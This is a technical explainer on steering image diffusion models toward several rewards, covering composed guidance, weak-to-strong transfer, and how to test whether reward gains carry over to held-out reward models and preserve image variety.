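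Dividing by a density can produce a target that isn't a valid probability distribution. Suppose the anchor and the wanted model are the same bell curve with variance 1, and the unwanted model, which has one narrow style, has variance 0.25. At strength k, the target's precision (the inverse of its variance) is 1 + k · (1 − 4), or 1 − 3k, which reaches zero at k = 1/3. At higher strengths, the formula assigns more density to images further from the centre, without limit, so the probabilities can't add up to one. Lu and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen.

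### Why the sampler misses its stated target

Even when the target distribution p* exists, adding the models' scores doesn't sample from it. A sampler for p* needs the score of p* after noising, which requires multiplying and dividing the densities of finished images before adding noise. Each model in CGG has learned the score of its own noisy images, so summing the scores combines densities that already include noise. The results differ because adding noise averages a density over nearby images, and averaging a product of densities generally doesn't give the product of their averages.

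The combined score of two aligned models can point away from the images their product would give. Suppose an image is a single number and the models have equal weights. The appeal model produces 0 or 6, and the prompt model 0 or 10, each with equal probability. Only 0 is possible under both, so the product always gives 0, and its noisy images are also centred on 0. But at a noise level of 20, the appeal model's noisy images are centred on 3 and the prompt model's on 5, so the combined score points towards about 4 instead of 0.

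Later steps don't always correct this. If a run is at 8 when little noise remains, the appeal model's clean-image estimate is 6 and the prompt model's is 10. Their average is 8, so the run ends at 8, a number neither model would produce.

Cheng and colleagues' swap leads to the same error. Multiplying noisy densities takes the expected exponential of each reward separately, while the target needs the expected exponential of their weighted sum. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that CGG isn't guaranteed to reach its target, even with perfect models. They mention extra random moves at each noise level and a particle method that reweights the samples as possible remedies, but leave both for later work.

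### Five preferences at once

Lu and colleagues tested CGG on SDXL with 500 prompts and five pairs of models, all at strength 1. Three pairs subtract the base model from one fine-tuned for PickScore, safety or ImageReward. The other two subtract an unwanted model. One subtracts a model trained on images with less red from one trained on reddened images, and the other subtracts the anime model Animagine from the photographic model RealVisXL.

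Safety is the share of images that pass a detector for unsafe content. The redness score, from 1 to 10, compares the red channel with the average of all three channels. Realness uses CLIP to measure how much better the image matches "a realistic photograph of" the prompt than "an anime illustration of" it. Feynman-Kac steering, which copies and drops candidates, used the average of five rewards. Parameter merging added the parameter changes from five fine-tuned models to the base model without scaling them down.

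| Method | PickScore | Safety | ImageReward | Redness | Realness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.11 | 0.958 | 0.857 | 5.91 | 3.50 |
| RealVisXL alone | 22.68 | 0.930 | 1.140 | 5.59 | 5.73 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 22.26 | 0.958 | 1.056 | 5.88 | 3.76 |
| Parameter merging | 22.18 | 0.937 | 1.149 | 6.50 | 2.37 |
| CGG | 22.48 | 0.974 | 1.210 | 5.94 | 4.12 |

CGG is the only method that improves on the base model in all five columns. The evidence is good for the two general preference scores, ImageReward and PickScore, but weak for redness, safety and realness. Redness rises by only 0.03, and CGG's 95% confidence intervals for safety and realness overlap those of both the base model and Feynman-Kac steering. Lu and colleagues repeated the run on another machine, and all five averages rose again. CGG beat the base model on 79% of prompts for ImageReward and 73% for PickScore, but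 on only 55% for redness and 53% for realness.

Equal strengths did not give the preferences equal influence. Lu and colleagues measured the average length of each pair's score difference, which was 26.3 for safety, 21.8 for realism, 10.8 for red, 9.0 for PickScore and 4.7 for ImageReward. The safety pair therefore had more than five times the influence of the ImageReward pair. CGG does not normalise the differences, so it has a form of the scale problem that affects weighted sums.

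The ImageReward pair probably contributed little to the rise in ImageReward. Its wanted model alone scores 0.834 on that reward, which is lower than the base model's score. RealVisXL scores 1.140, so the realism pair may account for much of the improvement. Someone who wanted only high preference scores and photographic images could use RealVisXL alone, with an eighth of the computation, though its images pass the safety detector less often.

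Parameter merging does better at lower strength. On the first 200 prompts, merging at 0.3 of full strength scored 22.57 on PickScore and 1.13 on ImageReward, close to CGG's 22.59 and 1.15. It scored higher than CGG on realness, 3.54 against 2.58, but worse on safety and redness. CGG's realness score is puzzling because it was 4.12 on all 500 prompts, while merging at full strength scored about the same on both sets, 2.23 and 2.37. The repeat run gave CGG 3.82 on all 500 prompts, which supports the higher figure. The comparison on the first 200 may not be reliable.

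The five-pair version needs eight network evaluations per step and eight models in memory. Lu and colleagues do not compare it with generating eight base-model images and keeping the best, which would take the same amount of denoising.

Subtraction gives clearer results when the aim is to avoid a style. Lu and colleagues gave SDXL 12 prompts that asked for the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation studio, then suppressed that style either with a negative prompt, which lists unwanted features in words, or by subtracting a public Ghibli-style model. At the same level of suppression, the negative prompt made many drawings look more like photographs, while subtraction with CGG kept them as illustrations. The similarity to the original picture was 0.82 with the negative prompt and 0.92 with CGG. In a similar test on Van Gogh's style, neither method made the pictures look more like photographs.

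CGG can also be used with reward-based selection. With the red pair alone, redness rose from 5.91 to 6.80, but PickScore fell from 22.11 to 21.85. When Feynman-Kac steering selected among the CGG candidates by PickScore, redness rose to 7.02 and PickScore to 22.26. A developer could therefore use fine-tuned models for some preferences and reward queries for others.

### Moving a reward from a small model to a large one

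Fine-tuning is expensive for the largest generators, and a new version of a generator normally requires new fine-tuning. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, fine-tune a small model instead and use it to steer a larger one from the same family. Their method, AlignGraft, runs three flow models at each step and combines their velocities:

v = v_large + k · (v_small,aligned − v_small)

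This has the same form as a CGG pair, with the large model as the anchor. Velocities can replace scores because, at a given noise level, the same linear formula converts one to the other for every model in the family. The subtraction cancels what the two small models share, including weaknesses, and leaves the change that fine-tuning made. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the large model generates as usual.

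The models must share the same compressed image space, text encoders and noising process. Each step requires two extra evaluations of the small model, but no reward queries or gradients. As with Diffusion Blend's strength control, k can be set above 1.

Xie and colleagues prove that each step follows its tilted distribution exactly, but this doesn't make the finished images exact samples from the tilted large model. The small pair learned a control term that averages over the ways the small base model would finish a noisy image, and the large model may finish it differently. If the large model can draw eight distinct turtles where the small model would blur them together, the pair will underestimate the reward the noisy image can reach.

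In experiments with Stable Diffusion 3.5, the steered large model improved on every reward that Xie and colleagues measured, and it could score higher than the small aligned model that guided it. They also transferred rewards within the FLUX family and to the video generator Wan. Rewards that depend on coarse structure transferred at a moderate k, while those that depend on fine detail needed a larger one. A user could add several small pairs, one per reward, but the pairs' errors would combine as they do in CGG.

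### Training one model to accept the weights

Another option is to train a single model that takes the user's preferences as an input. *ParetoSlider* gives the model reward weights and *MIRO* gives it reward levels, so one network can produce different trade-offs. Both need only one model in memory and avoid the error of combining separately trained models. But training has to cover the whole range of weights or levels, and adding a reward means retraining the model, whereas Diffusion Blend needs only one more aligned model.

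## Testing whether gains carry over to rewards the sampler never saw

Higher scores on the target rewards, which steer the sampler, may mean that the images have improved or only that they suit those particular reward models better. Researchers therefore also score the images with held-out rewards, which play no part in the steering. A method generalises well across rewards if the held-out scores rise with the target scores, or at least hold steady.

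### The protocol

A sound test has five steps.

1. Choose the target and held-out rewards before generating anything.
2. Tune settings such as alpha on separate prompts, using only the target rewards. A held-out reward that helps to choose alpha has become part of the steering.
3. Generate images for new prompts with the base model and with each steered sampler, keeping the number of denoising steps and the amount of fresh noise the same.
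4. Score the same images with every reward and record each change from the base model.
5. Compare samplers at equal target scores.

The last step matters because a weak sampler can preserve held-out scores simply by changing the images very little. Suppose sampler P raises the aesthetic score by 0.2 and lowers ImageReward by 0.05, while sampler Q raises the aesthetic score by 1.0 and lowers ImageReward by 0.15. If Q is weakened until it also gains only 0.2, its drop in ImageReward might shrink to 0.01, which would make it the better sampler at that level.

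The remedy is to run each sampler at several strengths, plot the held-out score against the target score, and compare the curves at the same target score. Dividing each sampler's held-out loss by its target gain is not enough, because the curves aren't straight and the ratio changes with strength. Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, found that once ImageReward was high, raising it further barely improved the score on GenEval, which checks whether images match their prompts. Matching target scores is unnecessary only when one sampler scores higher on both the target and the held-out reward.

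The held-out gain to expect depends on how strongly the two rewards are correlated. Suppose the scores of a prompt's images roughly follow bell curves, and the target reward r and the held-out reward h have correlation ρ. Tilting the base model's distribution by exp(r / alpha) then shifts the average of r by Var(r) / alpha and the average of h by Cov(r, h) / alpha. Measured in standard deviations, h shifts ρ times as far as r. The same ratio holds for best-of-N. With ρ = 0.5, picking the image with the highest target reward out of 96 raises the target reward by about 2.5 standard deviations and the held-out reward by about 1.25. A much smaller held-out gain suggests the sampler is exploiting something peculiar to the target reward.

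### Leaving one reward out at a time

A researcher with several target rewards can steer on all of them once, then repeat the run with each reward left out in turn, which takes m + 1 runs for m rewards. The table gives invented results for three rewards, as changes from the base model in standard deviations. Each run uses the steering strength that raises its target rewards by 0.8 on average.

| Steered on | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | PickScore |
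|---|---|---|---|
| All three | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| CLIPScore and PickScore | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Aesthetic score and PickScore | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Aesthetic score and CLIPScore | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.6 |

When PickScore is left out of the target, it still improves by two thirds as much as when it is included, so it adds little to the other two rewards. CLIPScore falls below the base model's score unless the sampler steers on it, so a user who cares about prompt match needs to include it. The three held-out changes average +0.13, but the average doesn't show the loss on CLIPScore, so each change needs to be reported separately.

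A reward that isn't a target can also rise because it resembles one that is. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduced the training method CaPO, describes generators fine-tuned on one reward and scored on others. Training on MPS, a learned preference score, also raised VILA. The paper attributes this partly to a correlation between the two, since an image's looks affect both. But fine-tuning on VILA with DPO, a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse images, sharply lowered VQAscore, a measure of how well an image matches its prompt.

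Holding out PickScore while steering on HPSv2 and ImageReward is an easy test, because all three were trained on people's choices between images. A harder test holds out every reward trained on such choices.

### Two measures of variety

Held-out rewards score images one by one, so they can't show that the images have started to look alike. Kim and colleagues also use two measures of variety to test DAS, their sampler that combines guidance, resampling and tempering.

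The first is truncated CLIP entropy (TCE), which *Measuring Diversity in Co-creative Image Generation* (2024) defines. One converts every image in a set to its CLIP vector, computes the covariance matrix of the vectors, and takes its K largest eigenvalues ℓ_1, …, ℓ_K. These are the variances along the K directions in which the images differ most. Then

TCE = (K / 2) · log(2πe) + ½ · Σ_k log ℓ_k

which is the entropy of a bell curve with those variances. Shrinking the spread by 10% in every direction lowers the TCE by about 0.1 · K, or roughly 2 points at K = 20. The set must contain more than K images, since otherwise some of the eigenvalues are zero. Variety among the prompts counts too. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, Stable Diffusion v1.5 scored 39.8 on animal prompts and 46.0 on the more varied prompts of HPDv2, so TCE values are comparable only for the same prompts.

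The other measure uses LPIPS, a distance between two images that follows human judgements of similarity. It comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which compared the internal features of image networks with a large set of such judgements. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, describes the calculation. LPIPS passes both images through an image classifier and records the activations of several layers (five in the network VGG16). It then scales each channel by a learned weight, takes the difference between the two images' activations, averages it over all positions, and adds up the layers. Kim and colleagues report the mean LPIPS distance between pairs of images, which is zero if all the images are identical.

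TCE mainly measures differences in what the images show, and LPIPS mainly measures differences in how they look. Neither metric distinguishes wanted from unwanted variety, so a sampler that spoiled each image in a different way could score well on both.

### The held-out test of DAS

Kim and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the aesthetic score in one experiment and on PickScore in another. HPSv2 and ImageReward were the held-out rewards in both. The aesthetic score experiment used animal names as prompts, and the PickScore experiment used prompts from HPDv2. The evaluation prompts were not used to train the fine-tuned models.

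The fine-tuned baselines were DDPO, AlignProp with and without a KL penalty, and TDPO, a reinforcement-learning method meant to limit over-optimisation. The PickScore experiment also included a model fine-tuned with DPO. Three guidance methods, DPS, FreeDoM and MPGD, steered generation using an estimate of the clean image.

Eight plots show the two held-out rewards and the two variety measures against each target reward. The fine-tuned models mostly lie at the bottom right, with high target scores but low held-out scores and little variety. Adding a KL penalty to AlignProp did not change this pattern. TDPO also over-optimised the aesthetic score, and it tended to gain too little on PickScore. The guidance methods lie mostly at the top left because they preserved held-out scores and variety but barely raised the target score. DAS lies at the top right in every plot.

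The guidance methods look safe because they barely raise the target score. This can't explain DAS's results on the held-out rewards, because its target scores were similar to or higher than those of the fine-tuned models. The aesthetic experiment is a harder test than the PickScore one. The aesthetic score ignores the prompt, while both held-out rewards, HPSv2 and ImageReward, take it into account. Steering could easily have raised the aesthetic score at their expense, as it did when Kim and colleagues switched off tempering. PickScore has much in common with both held-out rewards, so its gains are more likely to carry over.

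The averages for the PickScore experiment, along with a repeat on SDXL, are as follows.

| Generator | PickScore (target) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | TCE | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.220 | 0.284 | 0.41 | 46.0 | 0.662 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 with DAS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 1.06 | 46.0 | 0.647 |
| SDXL | 0.225 | 0.285 | 0.82 | 46.1 | 0.568 |
| SDXL fine-tuned with DPO | 0.23 | 0.29 | 1.24 | 46.7 | 0.61 |
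| SDXL with DAS | 0.255 | 0.306 | 1.40 | 46.1 | 0.608 |

DAS raised both held-out rewards on both generators and left variety about the same, using only four particles on SDXL. The DPO model gained 0.42 on ImageReward while its PickScore rose by at most 0.01. DAS gained 0.58, with a much larger rise in PickScore. DAS gives better images by these measures, but the table doesn't show which method would have the higher ImageReward at the same PickScore.

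At equal computation, DAS beat best-of-N and plain SMC on held-out HPSv2 as well as on PickScore.

### When reward queries are limited

Some rewards are hard to query often, for example when people supply the scores. Kim and colleagues simulated this by treating the aesthetic score as a black box and limiting each method to 1,024 queries. Each method repeatedly generates some images, queries their scores, fits a fast differentiable approximation to all the scores so far, and uses it to steer the next images.

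The baseline, SEIKO, fine-tunes the generator on the approximation using AlignProp with a KL penalty. The alternative leaves the generator unchanged and steers it using DAS with four particles. Both methods have a UCB version, which uses a linear model as the approximation, and a Bootstrap version, which uses an ensemble. Both versions use optimistic estimates for images whose reward is uncertain, which encourages exploration.

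| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | TCE | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS-UCB | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 41.1 | 0.66 |
| SEIKO-UCB | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 38.5 | 0.51 |
| DAS-Bootstrap | 6.73 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 40.6 | 0.65 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 6.51 | 0.25 | −1.01 | 40.4 | 0.49 |

The two UCB versions have similar scores on the target reward, aesthetic score, differing by only 0.11. Their ImageReward scores differ by 1.56, far too much for that small difference to explain. SEIKO's pictures also had distorted animals. The table omits the base model, but Kim and colleagues report that DAS improved on it by up to 20% in both target and held-out rewards.

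When the same approach was used to make JPEG files smaller, with 4,096 queries, the average file shrank from 116 kilobytes to 84 with DDPO and 71 with DAS-UCB, while held-out CLIPScore stayed at 0.26 with both. With DAS, one measure of variety, TCE, rose from 39.8 to 43.4, but another, LPIPS distance, fell from 0.66 to 0.62. The plainer backgrounds in the compressed images may explain the fall, since they make the pictures look more alike even when the animals differ.

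All these experiments steer on one reward at a time. When Kim and colleagues combined the aesthetic score with CLIPScore, they reported only those two scores. They could have scored the same images with HPSv2 or ImageReward without generating any more.

### Search methods at equal computation

Ye and colleagues tested Spectral Evolution Search, which evolves the coarse part of the starting noise, more broadly. They ran it five times, using CLIPScore, PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and the aesthetic score once each as the target, and scored every run on the other four rewards. It beat the competing methods on the target each time and generally beat them on the other rewards too, though not necessarily on every one. They did not compare the methods at equal target scores, but this matters little because Spectral Evolution Search was ahead on both the target and the other rewards. The results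 appear only as bar charts.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the gains reflect better images. They say this is because freezing the fine part of the noise prevents the search from adding tiny patterns that raise reward scores without improving the image. This can't explain a lead over best-of-N, which can't add such patterns either because it chooses among ordinary images from the base model. They found that direct noise optimisation, which follows gradients, was the method most prone to adding these patterns, and they left it out of their main comparisons.

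They also plotted the aesthetic score against the LPIPS distance after every 20 queries, from 20 to 200, which lets readers compare methods at the same target score. Spectral Evolution Search kept more variety at a given score, while the particle methods lost variety early.

Guimarães and Perona compared nine ways of sampling at equal computation, with ImageReward as the target and HPSv2 and GenEval held out. Their method, progressive seed pruning, starts from eight noise seeds, then keeps the best four a quarter of the way through and the best two at halfway. This takes as many denoising steps as four full runs. They didn't match the methods on ImageReward score, but some pairs had almost the same score.

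| Generator | Sampler | ImageReward (target) | HPSv2 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Base model | −0.159 | 0.257 | 0.434 |
| | Progressive seed pruning | 0.827 | 0.278 | 0.574 |
| | BFS | 0.820 | 0.263 | 0.564 |
| SDXL | Base model | 0.431 | 0.275 | 0.529 |
| | DSearch | 1.186 | 0.301 | 0.589 |
| | Feynman-Kac steering | 1.189 | 0.284 | 0.627 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Base model | 1.045 | 0.297 | 0.713 |
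| | Best-of-four | 1.336 | 0.304 | 0.747 |
| | BFS | 1.343 | 0.285 | 0.747 |

DSearch is a tree search that branches from promising candidates. BFS is Feynman-Kac steering with less random resampling and selection that grows stricter during the run. In all three pairs, the sampler that copies particles has the lower HPSv2 score. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, BFS raised ImageReward by 0.30 but lowered HPSv2 below the base model's level. These pairs are not independent evidence about copying, because BFS and Feynman-Kac steering share most of their procedure.

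The added noise might also have contributed to the drop in HPSv2. Stable Diffusion 3.5 normally runs without fresh noise, so Guimarães and Perona added some for the methods that need it. They chose the largest amount that didn't lower ImageReward, but that amount may still have lowered HPSv2. But three other methods with the same added noise kept HPSv2 between 0.294 and 0.297, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

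The choice of held-out measure can change which method looks better. In the SDXL pair, DSearch and Feynman-Kac steering reach the same ImageReward, but DSearch is clearly ahead on HPSv2 and Feynman-Kac steering is clearly ahead on GenEval.

Guimarães and Perona then repeated the experiment with HPSv2 as the target, which lets us calculate how much of the gain from steering on HPSv2 directly is kept when steering on ImageReward instead. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, progressive seed pruning raised HPSv2 by 0.031 when it steered on HPSv2 and by 0.021 when it steered on ImageReward, or 68% as much. The figure is 66% on SDXL and 47% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering on ImageReward gave higher GenEval scores on v1.5 (0.574 against 0.541) and SDXL (0.645 against 0.625), but steering on HPSv2 gave a slightly higher score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 (0.753 against 0.747).

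### Whether more target rewards help

Steering on more rewards might improve scores on held-out rewards, because an image that scores well on several reward models is less likely to exploit a flaw in any one of them. But each reward added to the steering can no longer serve as an independent test. If a developer has five rewards and steers on all five, a rise in all five scores shows only that the optimisation worked.

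The correlation argument gives a rough rule for when an extra reward helps. Let rewards A and B have equal spread and correlation c with each other, and let their correlations with the held-out judge be a and b. The correlation between the equally weighted sum and the judge is then

(a + b) / √(2 + 2c)

and, for the same number of candidates, adding B helps if this is larger than a. If a and b are both 0.5 and the two rewards are unrelated, the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.71. If A and B are near copies, it stays at 0.5. If a is 0.6 and B has nothing to do with what the judge measures, it falls to 0.42. An added reward should therefore be relevant to the judge and different from the existing targets.

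Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared search guided by a single reward with search guided by three in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. For each of the 200 prompts in the benchmark DrawBench, they generated about 96 images with FLUX.1-dev and kept the best according to the aesthetic score, CLIPScore, ImageReward or all three together. Gemini 1.5 Flash, used as an independent judge, graded each image from 0 to 100 on accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance. The last column gives the average.

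| Search guided by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

The combination received the highest grade from this broad judge, even though it achieved only 46% of the possible gain on the aesthetic score, 55% on CLIPScore and 72% on ImageReward. Adding rewards left fewer judges for independent testing, but it also improved the images by this broad measure.

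Searching on either the aesthetic score or CLIPScore lowered the other. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, by analogy with reward hacking. The term is rather strong here, because every candidate was an ordinary image from the base model and the grade rose in both cases. The losses look more like a mild conflict between visual appeal and prompt match.

The result reversed on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks colours, shapes, textures, positions, numbers and complex scenes. ImageReward alone beat the combination in all six categories. The texture score was 0.629 without search, 0.736 with ImageReward, 0.720 with all three rewards and 0.583 with the aesthetic score alone. Ma and colleagues attribute the combination's lower scores to the aesthetic score, which agrees with the rule above, since the benchmark doesn't measure beauty. ImageReward may have had some advantage on colour,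 shape and texture because it is built on BLIP, as is the model used to score those categories. But it also led on spatial position, which is scored with a separate object detector.

Ma and colleagues ranked the candidates for each prompt on each reward and kept the image with the best average rank, instead of adding scores. Ranks have the same spread for every reward and every prompt, which solves the scaling problem of weighted sums. In the earlier example of images scoring (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.9, 0.9), the balanced image has the lowest equally weighted sum, but all three tie on average rank. The drawback of ranking is that a tiny lead counts as much as a huge one.

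Ma and colleagues tried single rewards and all three together but no pairs, so this is still not a leave-one-out test. Searching on CLIPScore alone raised held-out ImageReward from 0.97 to 1.22. A search on CLIPScore and the aesthetic score together would have shown whether adding the second reward increases or reduces that gain. In another experiment, they searched with a version of SDXL fine-tuned with DPO and replaced ImageReward with PickScore in the combination. PickScore rose from 22.54 to 23.54, with small gains on the aesthetic score and CLIPScore. The search targeted all three rewards, so this experiment had no held-out reward.

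Studies of training also suggest that adding rewards can help. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), a generator trained only on GenEval learned to leave out backgrounds and simplify its compositions. Training on several rewards weakened and delayed these shortcuts, but they could still dominate a long training run, so the paper recommends stopping early.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* measures the effect of adding a penalty for breaking the prompt's constraints to training that already combined a preference reward with rewards for including what the prompt asks for. The penalty raised the win rate under an independent judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, by 4.9 percentage points when the preference reward was PickScore and by 7.1 points with a different one. Applying the penalty uniformly to all prompts could over-correct.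 An audit of 205 failures still found garbled or unrequested writing, and photographic images where the prompt had asked for another style.

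## What held-out rewards fail to detect

A held-out reward may share the target reward's errors, so both scores can rise without the images improving. Because it scores each image separately, its average can also rise while the images for a prompt become more alike. Most reward models in use also overlook the same faults, such as misplaced objects and distorted limbs.

### How closely the reward models are related

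PickScore (Kirstain et al.) and HPSv2 (Wu et al.) are both fine-tuned from OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, an open version of CLIP, for 4,000 steps with a batch size of 128. ImageReward (Xu et al.) started from a different network, BLIP, but its prompts and images come from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and pictures. About three quarters of HPSv2's training prompts also come from DiffusionDB.

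| Reward model | Starting network | Prompts | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | app users' own | Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL variants and a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| HPSv2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | DiffusionDB, rewritten by ChatGPT, and photo captions | about half Stable Diffusion, the rest mainly DALL·E 2, CogView2 and photos |
| ImageReward | BLIP | DiffusionDB | DiffusionDB |

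Some of this carries over to newer reward models. HPSv3 starts from a different network, but its training set keeps HPSv2's prompts (*HPSv3*, 2025). Its builders also used an aesthetic predictor to choose 57,759 high-quality images, keeping the top 10% in each category.

The reward models predict the human choices in each other's test sets well. On HPSv2's test set, PickScore matched people's choices 79.8% of the time, slightly more often than one person's choice matched another's. On ImageReward's test set, HPSv2 matched 65.7% of choices and ImageReward itself matched 65.1%. The LAION aesthetic score matched 76.8% of choices on HPSv2's test set without using the prompts, so the images' appearance alone predicts most of those choices.

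Agreement of this kind is a problem if the models make the same errors, and there is some evidence that they do. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) compares reward models with human ratings from SEA-VL, a Southeast Asian image dataset. On 500 pairs of images, ImageReward agreed with the human ratings about which image was better only 39.4% of the time, and HPSv2 38.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and luck would rarely move the result by more than five points. However, the two models may have failed on different pairs. The pairs were also random, so the two images may have had different prompts, and neither model learned to compare images across prompts.

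A held-out reward that is unrelated to the target isn't necessarily a good judge. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) reports that, in a training dataset, the aesthetic score had almost no correlation with PickScore (−0.05) or CLIPScore (−0.07), but it also had almost none with people's choices (0.01). CLIPScore and HPS had higher but still weak correlations with those choices (0.13 and 0.10).

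### How a shared error raises both scores

Suppose the target reward r and the held-out reward h are

r = q + s + e_1

h = q + s + e_2

where q is the image's real quality, s is an error that both rewards make, such as favouring vivid colours, and e_1 and e_2 are separate errors. Let all the candidates for a prompt be equally good, so that q is constant, and let the three errors be independent with a standard deviation of 1. Each reward then has a standard deviation of √2, and their correlation is 0.5.

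Picking the image with the highest r out of 96 raises r by about 2.5 standard deviations, or 3.5 points. Half of that gain comes from s, so h also rises by about 1.8 points, or 1.25 of its own standard deviations. A researcher would expect this rise in h from two rewards with a correlation of 0.5, yet the chosen image is no better than the others. Stronger steering can make the image worse while raising both rewards. For example, if it raises s by 3 and lowers q by 1, both rewards rise by 2.

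Xu and colleagues' results show how much images really improve when a held-out reward rises. They used three reward models to pick the best of 64 images from Stable Diffusion v1.4, and to fine-tune the generator by passing the reward gradient back through a late denoising step. People then compared the resulting images with the base model's.

| Method | Reward model used | ImageReward | Preferred to base model |
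|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.11 | – |
| Best of 64 | HPS | 0.63 | 67% |
| Best of 64 | PickScore | 0.70 | 72% |
| Best of 64 | ImageReward | 1.34 | 73% |
| Fine-tuning | HPS | 0.47 | 53% |
| Fine-tuning | PickScore | 0.46 | 57% |
| Fine-tuning | ImageReward | 0.61 | 58% |

Selecting images with PickScore raised held-out ImageReward by 0.60, and people clearly preferred the results, so the held-out gain was real. Selecting with ImageReward itself doubled that gain but added only one percentage point to the win rate. *Flash-BoN* (2026) warns of this bias, in which using the same reward model to select and score images makes a method look artificially strong.

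Held-out rewards may be less reliable for judging fine-tuning. Training on HPS raised held-out ImageReward by 0.37, about 70% of the gain from choosing the best of 64 images by HPS. But people preferred the fine-tuned model's images only 53% of the time, compared with 67% for the best-of-64 images. This is probably because following a gradient, unlike selection, can create features that several reward models score highly but people don't like. If so, a held-out gain is stronger evidence of better images when a sampler only selects than when it follows gradients.

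Researchers can reduce the problem by defining "held out" strictly. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) exclude any measure that uses the same encoder as the training reward or a closely related one. By that rule, HPSv2 is not a held-out reward for a sampler steered by PickScore. ImageReward would pass, although its training images came from the same family of generators.

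### High scores for images that look alike

Passaro and colleagues also show that a held-out reward can improve while variety collapses. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to pass GenEval's object checks, only weakly constraining it to stay close to the base model. Every 30 steps, they generated 64 images for each of 256 prompts. They measured variety with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. DreamSim diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

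On GenEval prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.84 to 1.12 in the first 30 steps, while DreamSim diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward later reached about 1.2, and diversity settled at around 0.16, roughly half its original value. On DrawBench, which has more varied prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.86 to 1.03 in the first 30 steps and diversity fell from 0.274 to 0.186. Passaro and colleagues therefore report held-out rewards but do not use them to measure reward hacking (over-optimisation).

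A model's average reward can rise even as its images become less varied. Four different images that score 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 average 1.05, while four copies of the third image average 1.1. Adding more rewards doesn't help. A released model trained on GenEval, PickScore and related preference rewards had an ImageReward of 1.48, the highest in the comparison, but a diversity of only 0.102.

Passaro and colleagues' remedy is an extra reward that compares each image with other images:

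bonus(x) = average distance from x to the model's other images − average distance from x to the base model's images

The first term, a bonus, discourages near-copies, and the second, the usual penalty, discourages drifting away from the base model. Two other versions of the bonus used DreamSim and the statistics of image features. At a GenEval score of 0.96, the three versions had diversities of 0.193 to 0.225, against 0.174 with the usual penalty alone. ImageReward and PickScore were comparable across these models, so they would not have shown which ones kept more variety.

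This result is about fine-tuning, which changes the network for every starting noise. A sampler doesn't change the network, and separate runs still start from different noise, so a collapse on this scale isn't inevitable. But the same arithmetic applies to samplers, because a strong tilt concentrates the target distribution on few images, and particles from one run may be recent copies of each other.

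How one measures variety also matters. Kim and colleagues' tests of DAS used truncated CLIP entropy (TCE) on sets of images that covered many prompts. Suppose differences between images for the same prompt make up a fifth of the variance in every direction. If steering halved that part, TCE at K = 20 would fall by only about 1 point, compared with about 7 if it were computed separately for each prompt. The steady TCE of DAS therefore rules out a general collapse, but it is weaker evidence about variety within a prompt.

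### Faults that reward models miss

Su and colleagues' tests with true and false captions show which faults the reward models miss. The table gives the percentage of correct choices; guessing would score 50%.

| What the captions differ in | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of the same things (Winoground) | 55.4 | 56.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 66.9 |
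| An invented addition (SugarCrepe) | 89.9 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 79.9 |
| Swapped attributes (SugarCrepe) | 71.9 | 83.9 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| Spatial relations (CVBench) | 53.5 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 48.9 | 79.1 |
| Number of objects (CVBench) | 57.8 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 62.7 |
| Number of objects (CountBench) | 82.6 | 63.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 87.2 |

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 did well at detecting additions but were close to chance on spatial relations. If a sampler puts a cat on the wrong side of a sofa, all three may give the image a high score, so their agreement isn't evidence that the layout is right. HPSv3 did best on spatial relations but was worse than ImageReward at detecting additions and swapped attributes.

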